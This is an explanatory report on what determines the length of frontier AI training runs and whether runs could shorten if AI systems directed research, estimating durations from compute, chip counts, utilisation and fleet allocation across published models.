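# How long frontier AI training runs take, and whether they would shorten if AI systems directed the research

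## What sets the length of a training run

In a training run, a developer fits an AI model to data by gradually adjusting its parameters, the numbers its behaviour depends on, until it does its task well. Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters. Training a leading language model takes thousands of specialised chips and lasts weeks or months. The run length is the calendar time from the first training step to the last, including any stops for repairs.

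Training runs used to be much shorter. In the research group Epoch AI's table of notable models, the original Transformer (the 2017 design behind today's language models) took three and a half days to train. OpenAI's GPT-3 took 15 days in 2020, and GPT-4, released in 2023, took 95. Six models in the table used more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers), and all six took between 89 and 104 days, even though the largest, xAI's Grok 3, used about 30 times as much computation as the smallest, Mistral Large. So the amount of computation does not determine the length of a run by itself. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's research centre, also puts the usual length of a state-of-the-art run at two to four months, though it drew on Epoch's data.

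### One step, many times over

A training run repeats the same step many times. At each step, the chips process a batch of data, which for a language model is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). In the forward pass, the model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the chips measure the error. In the backward pass, the chips work back through the same calculations to find which way to change each parameter to reduce the error. They then pool their results and change all the parameters slightly, which is called the update. The next step starts from the updated parameters with a new batch.

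The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI company Reflection trained a language model called Beam. Reflection reports that 3,547 steps were 0.75% of the main run, which implies about 473,000 steps in total, each on roughly 50 million tokens. The run used 6,144 chips and took 21.9 days, or about four seconds per step on average.

No chip can start the next training step until all of them have finished the current one and exchanged results, so a slow chip delays the rest and a broken one can stop the run. The steps must also run in order, because each starts from the parameters the previous one produced. Adding chips can split each batch into smaller shares, but it can't make the steps run at the same time.

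### What counts as the run

The 21.9 days cover only pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of data (23.8 trillion tokens for Beam). This produces a base model, which post-training turns into something people can use. Post-training relies partly on selected examples but mainly on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behavior earned a good score. Some developers add a short stage between the two, called midtraining. Reflection's took about four days and taught Beam, among other things, to handle very long documents. Beam's main reinforcement learning campaign then took about four weeks on about 10,500 chips. Beam's training therefore took about three weeks if one counts only pretraining, or nearly eight if one also counts midtraining and the main reinforcement learning campaign.

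Post-training time is also harder to estimate from chip speeds. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a smaller model, explains that much of the hardware's speed goes unused because the model generates text piece by piece, the chips stop often to synchronise, and the batches are small. In Beam's campaign, between four and five chips generated attempts for every chip used to train the model on them.

The eight weeks are only part of the development cycle. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a series of often overlapping stages, from collecting and cleaning data to monitoring after release. Before its final run, Reflection trained a "ladder" of trial models, from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, and tested every proposed change to the recipe on it. The gap between models can therefore be much longer than a run. In March 2025 the research organisation Forethought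 estimated, in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, that a frontier run took about three months and that frontier releases were one to two years apart.

Published durations do not always make clear what they measure. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, looks for both the elapsed time and the hardware hours of the final run. Its definition mentions that a stated duration might cover training alone or also include the evaluation and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) that follow. Anyone comparing two developers' figures has to check what each one covers.

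### The run-length identity

Erben and colleagues estimate the computation in a finished run by multiplying four numbers: how many chips the developer used, how fast each could go at best, how long the run lasted, and what share of that speed the developer achieved. Turned around, and with the time lost to failures split off as a separate factor, the same relation gives the length:

**run length = training compute / (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × useful time share)**

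The first step in estimating how long a planned run will take is to work out its training compute, the total number of FLOP it needs. Training a language model takes about two FLOP per active parameter for each token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, so the total is about six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens. Active parameters are those the model uses for a given token, which in many models are only some of its parameters. Beam, for example, has 501.3 billion parameters and uses 23.4 billion for each token.

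The same first step also uses peak speed and utilisation. Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for the fastest arithmetic the chip can do, and it depends on the number format (8-bit arithmetic typically runs twice as fast as 16-bit). Utilisation is the share of that peak that goes into training the model while the run is going, so a utilisation figure means little without knowing which peak it refers to. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range. Utilisation falls well short of 100% because chips wait for data to move through memory and for other calculations to finish.

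The number of chips a run can get is a separate question, because it depends on budgets, chip supply, and what else the developer wants the chips for.

The remaining factor is the useful time share, the share of the run length in which training moves forward and the progress is not later lost or repeated. When a run crashes, it restarts from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state, and the chips must redo any work done since then. This loss can be large, and the step on failures and restarts estimates it. According to *Apertus* (2025), the report on a Swiss open model, the main run used around 6 million chip-hours, not counting failures and downtime. That is equivalent to 61 days on 4,096 chips, but the developers thought 90 days realistic once overheads were included.

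Here are the terms for Beam's pretraining:

| Term | Beam | What an estimate starts from |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Active parameters and tokens |
| Number of chips | 6,144 | Budget, supply, competing uses |
| Peak speed per chip | 2,250 trillion FLOP per second | The chip's data sheet |
| Utilisation | 18% | Comparable runs |
| Useful time share | 77% | Rates of failure and restart times |

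With these inputs, the identity gives 20.2 days. The run took 21.9 calendar days, but Reflection used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 of them and reports an effective duration of 20.2 days. The exact match is partly luck, since the inputs are rounded and the 77% seems to count those 1.7 days as lost already. Compared with the full 21.9 days, the identity's result is 8% too low, which is still good for a formula with five inputs.

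An estimate of a run's length can count the same delay twice. After each restart, Beam's chips took time to return to full speed. Reflection included this slow period in utilisation, so its average was 18%, compared with a steady figure of 21%. An estimate that used the 18% and also lowered the share of useful time to account for slow restarts would overstate the run's length.

A second model shows how much the cluster's speed matters. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a run that the Marin project had just begun, with 23 billion active parameters and 18 trillion tokens. By the rule of six, that is about three quarters of Beam's compute, yet the run was planned to last about three months, roughly four times as long as Beam's. The longer time is due entirely to the difference in cluster speed, since Reflection's cluster did about five and a half times as much useful computation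 per day as Marin's plan implied.

### Floor, ceiling and choice

The identity is true by definition, whether a run lasts one day or ten years. Under it, a developer could keep halving the length of a run by doubling the number of chips, so whatever prevents this must be a factor the identity leaves out.

A floor is the shortest time a run can take. If each of Beam's 473,000 steps needed at least one second, for instance, the run could not finish in less than about five and a half days, however many chips it used. The way to look for a floor is to check how far adding chips can shorten a run.

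A ceiling is a length beyond which a run is possible but not worth doing. A developer who trains for three years will probably lose to one who starts two years later with better chips and methods.

Between the two, the developer has a choice. It might stop after three months to release the model before a rival does, even though a fourth month would have improved it further.

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022), the best-known economic argument about run length, gives an upper limit. It expected runs to stay under 14 to 15 months, and Epoch AI has since lowered that figure to about nine months. The limit is sometimes useful for forecasting, but it has no bearing on whether a run could take a week. The six runs of about 90 days also don't establish that a run of that size needs 90 days, since they may only reflect what six developers found convenient with the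 chips they had. Beam's three weeks are weaker evidence than they look, because its pretraining used less than a third of the compute of the smallest of those six.

If AI systems chose, ran and interpreted most experiments, they might find better methods very quickly but still be slowed down by the need to train each new model from scratch. Forethought replies that a developer can use a doubling of training efficiency to train an equally capable model in half the time. This works only if the developer can divide the training among enough chips, which a floor on run length would prevent. The worry therefore depends on the floor, and knowing the ceiling would not settle it.

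### Why the length matters for oversight

If developers have to train each new model from scratch, and each model does the research behind the next, then successive models must be at least one full training run apart. Three-month runs would allow at most four generations a year, and one-week runs at most 52. The training run is also part of the time people have to examine a model before its successor exists, for example to test it for dangerous abilities or to decide whether to let it keep directing research.

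The length of a training run sets a minimum time between models only if the later run has to wait for something the earlier model produces. Otherwise, a developer with enough chips can start a second run before the first has finished, and the finished models then arrive closer together than the length of either run. A developer can also skip the long run by post-training an existing base model again, so how often a new model needs a long run is a separate question. Where the later run does have to wait, any post-training or evaluation needed before the earlier model can start work on its successor adds to the minimum time.

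Regulators may already be short of time. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and it requires the developer to evaluate the model and reduce its risks. Erben and colleagues cite aggressive projections in which hundreds of models could pass that threshold by 2026, and they warn that the authorities may be unable to keep up because each assessment may need considerable technical expertise. Shorter runs would make this worse even if the number of developers stayed the same. A team that needs six weeks to assess a model can keep pace with one developer's three-month runs, but it would fall further behind with each one-week run.

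## Calculating a run's length from its compute and its chips

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, makes a good first test of the run-length identity because Meta published nearly every input. All 405 billion of the model's parameters are active for every token. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta gives a pretraining budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which by the rule of six corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens. The run used up to 16,384 H100s, a chip made by Nvidia. An H100 can do at most about 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and Meta got between 38% and 43% of that. At 40%, the identity gives:

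**3.8 × 10^25 / (16,384 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40) = 5.9 million seconds, or about 68 days**

The 68 days don't include interruptions. Meta reports that more than 90% of the elapsed time went into useful training, so the total comes to at most 75 days.

### Why the run did not take 54 days

Meta's paper gives 54 days as the length of a "snapshot period", a stretch of the pretraining over which Meta counted interruptions, but people often quote it as the length of the whole run. The whole run would have taken longer, because finishing in 54 days on 16,384 chips would have required about 50% utilisation with no stops, and Meta's best configuration reached 43%.

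Other figures suggest a run longer than 75 days. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) puts Llama 3.1 405B at 30.84 million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip used for one hour), which would take 78 days on 16,384 chips. Epoch AI lists the run at 89 days. The chip-hour total is compatible with 89 days if Meta used fewer than 16,384 chips for part of the run, since 30.84 million chip-hours over 89 days averages about 14,400 chips. Meta did part of the pretraining on only 8,192 chips. So the 75-day estimate is probably about two weeks too short, mainly because it assumes all 16,384 chips were in use throughout.

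A forecaster who knew only that Meta's cluster had about 24,000 H100s would have done much worse, because dividing the same computation among all of them gives 45 days, half of Epoch's figure. Announcements of new data centres usually give the total number of chips on the site, but a single run may use only some of them. Epoch AI also thinks developers can add newly bought chips partway through a run if they put in the engineering work. The calculation should therefore use the average number of chips used over the run.

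### From chip-hours to days

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists chip-hours directly, which makes the calculation much shorter. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Dividing the chip-hours by the number of chips gives 1,301 hours, or 54 days. The report also gives a rate of 3.7 days per trillion tokens, and at that rate the model's 14.8 trillion tokens take 55 days.

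This method doesn't need the training compute or the utilisation, the two inputs that outsiders most often get wrong. But the figures it does need exist only after the run, so it can't be used for forecasts. It can also underestimate the run's length if the developer leaves downtime out of its chip-hours, as the developers of Apertus did. DeepSeek says it never had to return to an earlier checkpoint and repeat work, so the underestimate is probably small for its run.

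The stages after pretraining added little to DeepSeek-V3's training time. Teaching it to handle long documents took 119,000 chip-hours, or about two and a half days on the full cluster, and post-training took 5,000 chip-hours, or about two and a half hours. A forecaster could ignore post-training for a model like DeepSeek-V3, but not for one like Beam.

### Which peak speed to use

DeepSeek trained V3 partly in 8-bit arithmetic, which makes it easy to underestimate the run's length from its compute. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, the rule of six gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At 40% of the H800's 16-bit peak, which is the same as the H100's, the estimate is 47 days, reasonably close to the true length. The chip's 8-bit peak is twice as high, so a forecaster who reads that V3 was trained in 8-bit and applies the usual 40% to that peak gets 23 days, less than half the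 true length.

The chip-hours imply that each chip averaged about 343 trillion useful FLOP per second, which is 35% of the 16-bit peak but only 17% of the 8-bit peak. DeepSeek sped up its training by using 8-bit arithmetic, but chips also spend time moving data and doing calculations that need higher precision, and faster multiplication doesn't reduce that time.

The error can be even larger with 4-bit arithmetic. On Nvidia chips that support it, the peak 4-bit speed is at least four times the peak 16-bit speed. Yet *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), a report on a small language model, found that training in Nvidia's 4-bit format was only about 20% faster overall than training in 16-bit. Only some of the multiplications used four bits, and the developers kept the parameters in 16-bit and several other quantities in 32-bit. A 20% gain in speed cuts a 60-day run to 50 days, while an estimate based on the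 peak speeds would be 15 days or less. The gain may differ for larger models, but they mix formats too. Nvidia pretrained Nemotron 3 Ultra in the 4-bit format but did not use that format for the last 16 of the model's 108 layers, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

The safest approach is usually to use the 16-bit peak with a utilisation figure measured against that peak, then adjust for any speed-up the developer reports for the whole run.

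Utilisation has two common definitions. To save memory, developers often have the chips discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. Hardware utilisation counts this repeated work, while model utilisation counts only the arithmetic that training the model requires. Calculating a run's length requires model utilisation. *MLSYSIM* (2026), which describes a tool for predicting the performance of AI hardware, cites a run on 6,144 Google chips with 57.8% hardware utilisation and 46.2% model utilisation. Using the hardware figure would make the estimated length a fifth too short.

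### Testing the formula on runs from 2026

When the inputs are right, the identity itself adds little error, as Beam's pretraining showed. Two much smaller runs in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) provide a cleaner test. The first trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using 80 chips that each sustained 382 trillion FLOP per second. The identity gives 9.3 hours, and the reported time was 9.9 hours. The second trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, using 160 chips that ran slightly faster. The identity gives 38 hours, and the reported time was 40 hours.

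Both estimates are about 6% low, probably because the rule of six leaves out some of the arithmetic in attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others. Multiplying the reported number of steps by the reported time per step also gives the run's length. The larger model took 254,313 steps at about 0.56 seconds each, or 39.6 hours. A developer can use this method early in a run, since a few hundred steps are enough to measure the time per step.

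For many large models, outsiders can estimate the compute but not the number of chips. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the AI company Magic says its training method matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about one fiftieth of the computation, and that this was around half of what GPT-3 needed. Combined with Epoch's figure for GPT-3, those ratios put V4 Pro's pretraining at roughly 8 × 10^24 FLOP. If each chip ran as fast as DeepSeek's did for V3, that is about 260,000 chip-days. The run could have taken 128 days on 2,048 chips or 26 days on 10,000, and the compute figure alone can't show which is more likely.

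### When the compute is a guess

Even the compute is often a guess, because the leading laboratories usually keep it secret. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that some people think xAI may have completed a run of 10^27 FLOP, while other estimates are closer to 10^26. According to Epoch's figures, xAI trained Grok 3 with 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. At that pace, the disputed run would have taken about 26 days if it used 10^26 FLOP and more than eight months if it used 10^27.

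Published compute figures also cover different stages of training. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small model, compares several models using the rule of six and discloses more than most reports about what the totals include. The figure for Limite includes pretraining and some post-training but not reinforcement learning. The figure for another model covers only a midtraining stage, and a third relies on the assumption that the model was trained on as many tokens as the previous generation. Dividing these figures by a cluster's speed would therefore give time estimates for different parts of training.

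Official disclosure would help, but perhaps only modestly. Under the guidance that *What Carries Forward?* uses, developers are to report one compute total for all stages, rounded to one significant figure. A developer could then report 10^26 FLOP for anything from 0.95 to 1.5 × 10^26. Even if the number of chips is known exactly, the longest run consistent with that figure is more than 50% longer than the shortest. The total also doesn't show how much of the compute went to pretraining.

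An outsider's estimate of a run's length is sometimes circular. Suppose an analyst assumes that a laboratory trained for three months on a cluster of known size, multiplies that time by the cluster's speed to estimate the compute, and publishes the result. Someone else who divides the compute by the cluster's speed will get three months back and may take this as confirmation, even if the compute estimate is badly wrong.

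### Claude models below 10^26 FLOP

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Some used considerably less. His colleague Sam McCandlish said outsiders generally overestimate Anthropic's training compute, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site IT之家. In March 2025, Willison (2025) recorded that Anthropic had told a writer that its Sonnet 3.7 would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model.

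On 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP takes 29 days. This is only arithmetic about an imaginary cluster. Anthropic has not given 29 days as the length of any run, and Kaplan's statement does not say how many chips the company used or of what kind. The answer depends heavily on both the number of chips and the utilisation:

| Number of H100s | Days at 20% utilisation | Days at 40% | Days at 60% |
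|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 357 | 179 | 119 |
| 50,000 | 117 | 59 | 39 |
| 100,000 | 59 | 29 | 20 |
| 200,000 | 29 | 15 | 10 |

*Days needed for 10^26 FLOP, with no time lost to failures. The peak speed is the H100's in 16-bit arithmetic.*

The lengths in the table range from ten days to almost a year, so the disclosure, which only caps the compute, is little help in estimating how long a run took. If Anthropic had 100,000 H100s or their equivalent for a run and kept them reasonably busy, a model under 10^26 FLOP needed about a month or less. A three-month run would imply fewer chips, lower utilisation or a lot of lost time.

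The 10^26 FLOP apparently includes post-training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification from McCandlish to that effect. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining, so applying one utilisation figure to the whole total is too simple. Suppose half of the 10^26 FLOP went into pretraining at 40% utilisation and half into reinforcement learning at 20%, all on the same 100,000 chips. Pretraining would take 15 days and reinforcement learning another 29. The total of 44 days is 1.5 times the simple estimate, while pretraining alone takes half as long as that estimate. I made up the even split and know of no basis for a better one.

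Kaplan's statement was about most Claude models, not all, so it may not cover the largest ones. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling, points out in a reply to backslashN that Anthropic's Fable models may have used more compute. He considers a case in which Fable 5.0 needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP. On the same 100,000 chips, this would take 88 days, close to the old three months.

Nesov also revised his earlier guess that Anthropic pretrained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, using computing power worth about 50,000 H100s. After the disclosure he considered a quarter of that compute, in 16-bit arithmetic and with computing power worth about 25,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation both versions take 88 days, because the second needs a quarter of the compute but has half as many chips, each running half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic. Correcting one input is therefore not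 enough if the others came from the same chain of guesses.

### How run lengths have changed

Epoch AI measured the trend in run lengths among frontier language models, meaning those among the five largest by training compute when published. It found 38 such models since 2020 with an estimated training time, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of that time against publication date. On this measure, runs became 1.4 times longer each year (90% confidence interval: 1.3 to 1.5), doubling about every two years. Across notable AI models of all kinds since 2010, excluding fine-tuned models, Epoch AI estimates that runs became 1.2 times longer each year, doubling about every four years.

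The confidence interval covers the uncertainty in fitting the line, but the durations vary in quality. For example, Epoch lists Meta's LLaMA-65B at 21 days. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) quotes the passage in which Meta gave that number. Meta used the same kind of calculation as this section, dividing 1.4 trillion tokens by the speed of its 2,048 chips, and added no time for failures. Other entries may be calendar times. If developers changed how they report durations over the years, that could explain some of the trend.

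Training times also vary widely around the trend line. ByteDance's MegaScale, Amazon's Titan and Abu Dhabi's Falcon-180B each used between 3.8 and 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP within about six months of each other, but Epoch lists their training times as 21, 48 and 180 days, respectively. LG's EXAONE 4.0 took 133 days in 2025, while Beam took about three weeks in 2026 and used more compute. Forecasters should give any information they have about a developer's cluster more weight than the trend.

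The trend is especially uncertain beyond 2023. If run lengths had kept growing 1.4 times a year, a run like GPT-4's would have taken about 180 days by early 2025, but Grok 3 took 90. The six runs above 10^25 FLOP in Epoch's data show no sign of growth in length between 2023 and 2025, so much of the measured rise must have come earlier. On Epoch's trend, runs would reach Epoch's nine-month limit around 2027, but the largest runs with known lengths seem to have levelled off well before that.

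Epoch attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. If that is a third in logarithmic terms, the usual way to divide up such growth, then for every thousandfold increase in compute, runs became ten times longer and computing speed rose a hundredfold. Once runs stop getting longer, all further growth has to come from more chips, faster chips or better use of them.

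## Working out how many chips a run can get

The run-length identity uses the average number of chips a developer devotes to the run. Outsiders more often have an estimate of the developer's fleet, meaning all the chips it owns or rents, and a single run gets only part of that fleet. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind about 1.6 million and Anthropic about 1.2 million. This unit counts each chip by its peak speed relative to an H100.

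### What else the chips do

Besides trial models like Reflection's, researchers train some models that the company never releases, and they generate artificial training data. Post-training and serving customers also take chips. Every chatbot answer requires computation (called inference), which can't be delayed for long. Some chips are idle at any given moment because they are spares, under repair or newly delivered. According to *Anthropic is Winning*, a newsletter article, Anthropic holds a daily meeting to divide its compute among uses.

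Most estimates of the shares come from company finances. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. Only about $500 million went to the final runs behind the models it released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the exercise for two Chinese companies whose stock-market filings disclosed their R&D compute:

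| Company and period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

Here, a final run includes post-training. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model whose compute Denain and Wu had to guess. Without that model and related models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%.

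The OpenAI figure also involves some guesswork. Part of the $5 billion is research compute whose cost OpenAI's accounts spread over "multiple years", and Epoch assumed two. Final runs accounted for about 8% of R&D compute spending if it was three years, and 12% if OpenAI didn't spread the cost at all. Denain and Wu warn that final runs probably accounted for a larger share of the actual arithmetic, because experiments use chips less efficiently. For estimating run length, though, spending is the more useful measure, since it roughly tracks how long each use occupies the chips.

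### Newer evidence

Inference took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, according to the same Epoch explorer, up from roughly a quarter of spending in 2024. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise to about $9 billion in 2025, but thinks the final run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5, so the share going to the flagship model's final run probably fell. Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion on inference in 2025 and $4.1 billion on training, which Epoch AI takes to cover all its R&D compute.

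The evidence for 2026 is less direct. Kaplan said that most of the year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 could do 10^26 FLOP in about two and a half days, or 0.7% of a year. Ten models of that size would have taken about 7% of the fleet's time over a year, or about 13% at 20% utilisation. The true share was probably lower because the fleet grew during 2026, though one or two much larger models could raise it.

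Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories report how they allocate compute. Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6% of its R&D compute during one week in July 2026 and AI-driven research used 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Neither figure is the share used for final training runs.

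*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) suggests that companies publish a full breakdown of their compute use every two weeks and have an auditor check it. Its sample disclosure has 64% of compute going to R&D that makes models more capable, 19% to customers and 7% idle. These percentages illustrate the format and are not estimates of actual compute use.

### A small share of the year can be a large share of the fleet

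A run that uses 10% of a year's compute can occupy a large part of the fleet while it lasts. If the fleet stays the same size all year and the run lasts three months, the run uses 40% of the chips for those months.

GPT-4.5 seems to have been a case like this. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably between May and September 2024. OpenAI's fleet grew from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 at the end of 2024, so steady growth would put it near 200,000 by mid-2024. On that estimate, the run used between a fifth and a half of OpenAI's chips. Yet it cost about $390 million, or 8% of the year's R&D compute spending, assuming middle values for the number of chips, the duration and the rental price.

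A forecaster who applied the 10% from the spending estimates to OpenAI's mid-2024 fleet would have estimated only 20,000 chips for GPT-4.5 and expected the run to last two to five times as long as it did. This is because the 10% is an average over a whole year, while the identity uses the run's share of the fleet during the run itself.

### How large a cluster can be

A developer that wanted to use its whole fleet for one run would have to combine chips at different sites. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that the largest site serving Anthropic at the end of 2025, an Amazon campus in Indiana, had the equivalent of 470,000 H100s, about 40% of Anthropic's fleet. An Amazon site in Mississippi, which Anthropic probably also used, had about 200,000, and the rest of the fleet was elsewhere. The fleet also included chips designed by Amazon, Google and Nvidia, which are hard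 to combine in a single run. Roughly a tenth of Anthropic's compute served customers through the cloud companies' own products, and a model developer may be unable to move those chips to research.

New chips also take time to become usable. In early 2025, the cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to install hardware and start earning money from it, but by the end of that year it needed only weeks, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. If chips took three months to go from sale to use, about 16 million were running by then. If they took six months, about 12 million were.

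A lack of power can delay a site even after the chips have arrived. xAI's Colossus in Memphis drew 280 megawatts in 2025, more than the local grid could supply, so the company brought in mobile generators, according to Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*. The generators let xAI finish the site in 122 days, while a data centre of that kind usually takes one to two years.

### Do longer lead times slow the growth of compute?

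Epoch AI has argued that these delays will slow the growth of developers' fleets. The argument starts from uncertainty about profits. Nobody knows whether a cluster a thousand times larger would pay for itself, so investors prefer to expand in smaller steps, perhaps tenfold each, and see what a step earns before paying for the next. But each step takes longer to complete than the last, because larger purchases run into slower kinds of construction:

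| What the developer has to do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory substantially | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

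Epoch's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. When Epoch made the argument, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and that stock was growing by a factor of 2.2 a year. At that pace OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch thought longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

So far the slowdown hasn't appeared. OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch's later figures, and it planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026. Its spending grew 2.4 times in 2025 and would grow about 3 times in 2026 under that plan. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and the amount installed that year was 2.7 times the amount installed in 2024.

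The largest single sites have also grown faster than before. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when a Google site in Papillion held it with about 80,000 H100-equivalents. The Indiana campus reached 300,000 in June 2025. Power takes longer to arrange than chips, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows that the power of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, compared with every 13 months in an earlier series for leading supercomputers. These comparisons are rough because the older figures count supercomputers and the newer ones count whole data centres, but neither shows a slowdown.

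This probably means that Epoch predicted the slowdown too early, but it doesn't show that lead times have stopped mattering. Many of the sites that opened in 2025 and 2026 reflect decisions that companies had to make a year or two earlier. Very large projects have also gone faster than the table's two to three years. Epoch AI (2025) found that builders can finish gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, 2026), a study of Anthropic's expansion, suggests that money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

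A developer can also expand its fleet faster than the world adds chips by taking over chips from other users. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from xAI, which had already built it. Anthropic and OpenAI together used about 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so there was still plenty they could take over. In a simple illustration from Epoch, their joint share starts at 20% and their fleets quadruple each year while the world's stock triples. They would then use about 80% of the world's compute within five years. After that, their fleets could grow only about as fast as chipmakers and builders add capacity, and Epoch's lead times would matter much more.

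Slower growth in a developer's chip fleet wouldn't immediately make its training runs longer. Epoch points out that a developer can keep increasing the compute in its largest runs for another year or two by giving them a larger share of the fleet.

### Joining several sites

If no single site has enough chips, a developer can split a run across several. Epoch AI expects limits on power to push developers to do this. Splitting a run is difficult because links between sites are slower than those within one.

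In 2024 Prime Intellect tested an extreme version of this by training INTELLECT-1, a language model with 10 billion parameters, on machines on three continents. The run used at most 14 machines at a time, each with eight H100s. Exchanging results over the internet after every step would have taken far too long, so each machine trained its own copy of the model for about 100 steps before the machines combined their changes. The chips spent 96% of the time computing when all the machines were in the United States, and 83% when they were spread around the world. The same number of steps therefore takes 4% longer within the United States, and 20% longer across the world, than it would if the chips never had to wait for the links.

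A frontier model is much larger, so the training sites would have to exchange far more data, but a large developer can pay for much faster links between them. INTELLECT-1 therefore shows that distance need not slow training much, at least with about 100 chips, but it is weaker evidence about runs with 100,000. Combining changes less often may also affect how much the model learns per step, and the 4% and 20% figures don't include that effect.

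### One run on a fleet of 500,000 chips

Suppose a developer has a fleet equal to 500,000 H100s and wants to train a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. As at OpenAI in 2025, half the fleet normally serves customers and half does R&D. The developer takes chips from R&D first and from customers only when it has no others left. Ignoring failures, and assuming the run can use all its chips efficiently (a technical question for a later step), the identity gives:

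| Share of fleet given to the run | Run length | Chips left for other R&D | Chips left for customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 176 days | 200,000 | 250,000 |
| 30% | 59 days | 100,000 | 250,000 |
| 50% | 35 days | 0 | 250,000 |
| 100% | 18 days | 0 | 0 |

The run uses about 211 million chip-hours in every row. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $420 million whether it takes 18 days or 176. The other uses also get the same total chip time over 176 days in every row, but a faster run leaves them fewer chips while it is running.

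Research can partly catch up afterwards. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of progress in AI software is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times R&D compute to the power 0.45. If labour stays the same, a run on 10% of the fleet, which cuts R&D compute by a fifth, slows progress by about 10%. The developer loses the equivalent of 17 days of research progress over almost six months. A run on 30% of the fleet cuts R&D compute by 60% and slows progress by about 34%, so the developer loses about 20 days' worth in two months. Tripling the number of chips therefore finishes the run 117 days sooner and loses only about three more days of research progress.

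If the run uses 50% of the fleet, experiments and all other post-training stop for 35 days, and the formula treats all of that time as lost. This overstates the loss, since researchers could still write code and study earlier results, but a month without experiments would be a large setback for a company that depends on finding better methods.

Customers can't catch up in the same way. If the developer gave the run 30% of the fleet but took the chips equally from both halves, customers would have 30% less capacity for 59 days. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that paying customers at Anthropic ran into usage limits and outages during a shortage. Developers may have little spare capacity to absorb a cut, because demand for generated text appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to serve it, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

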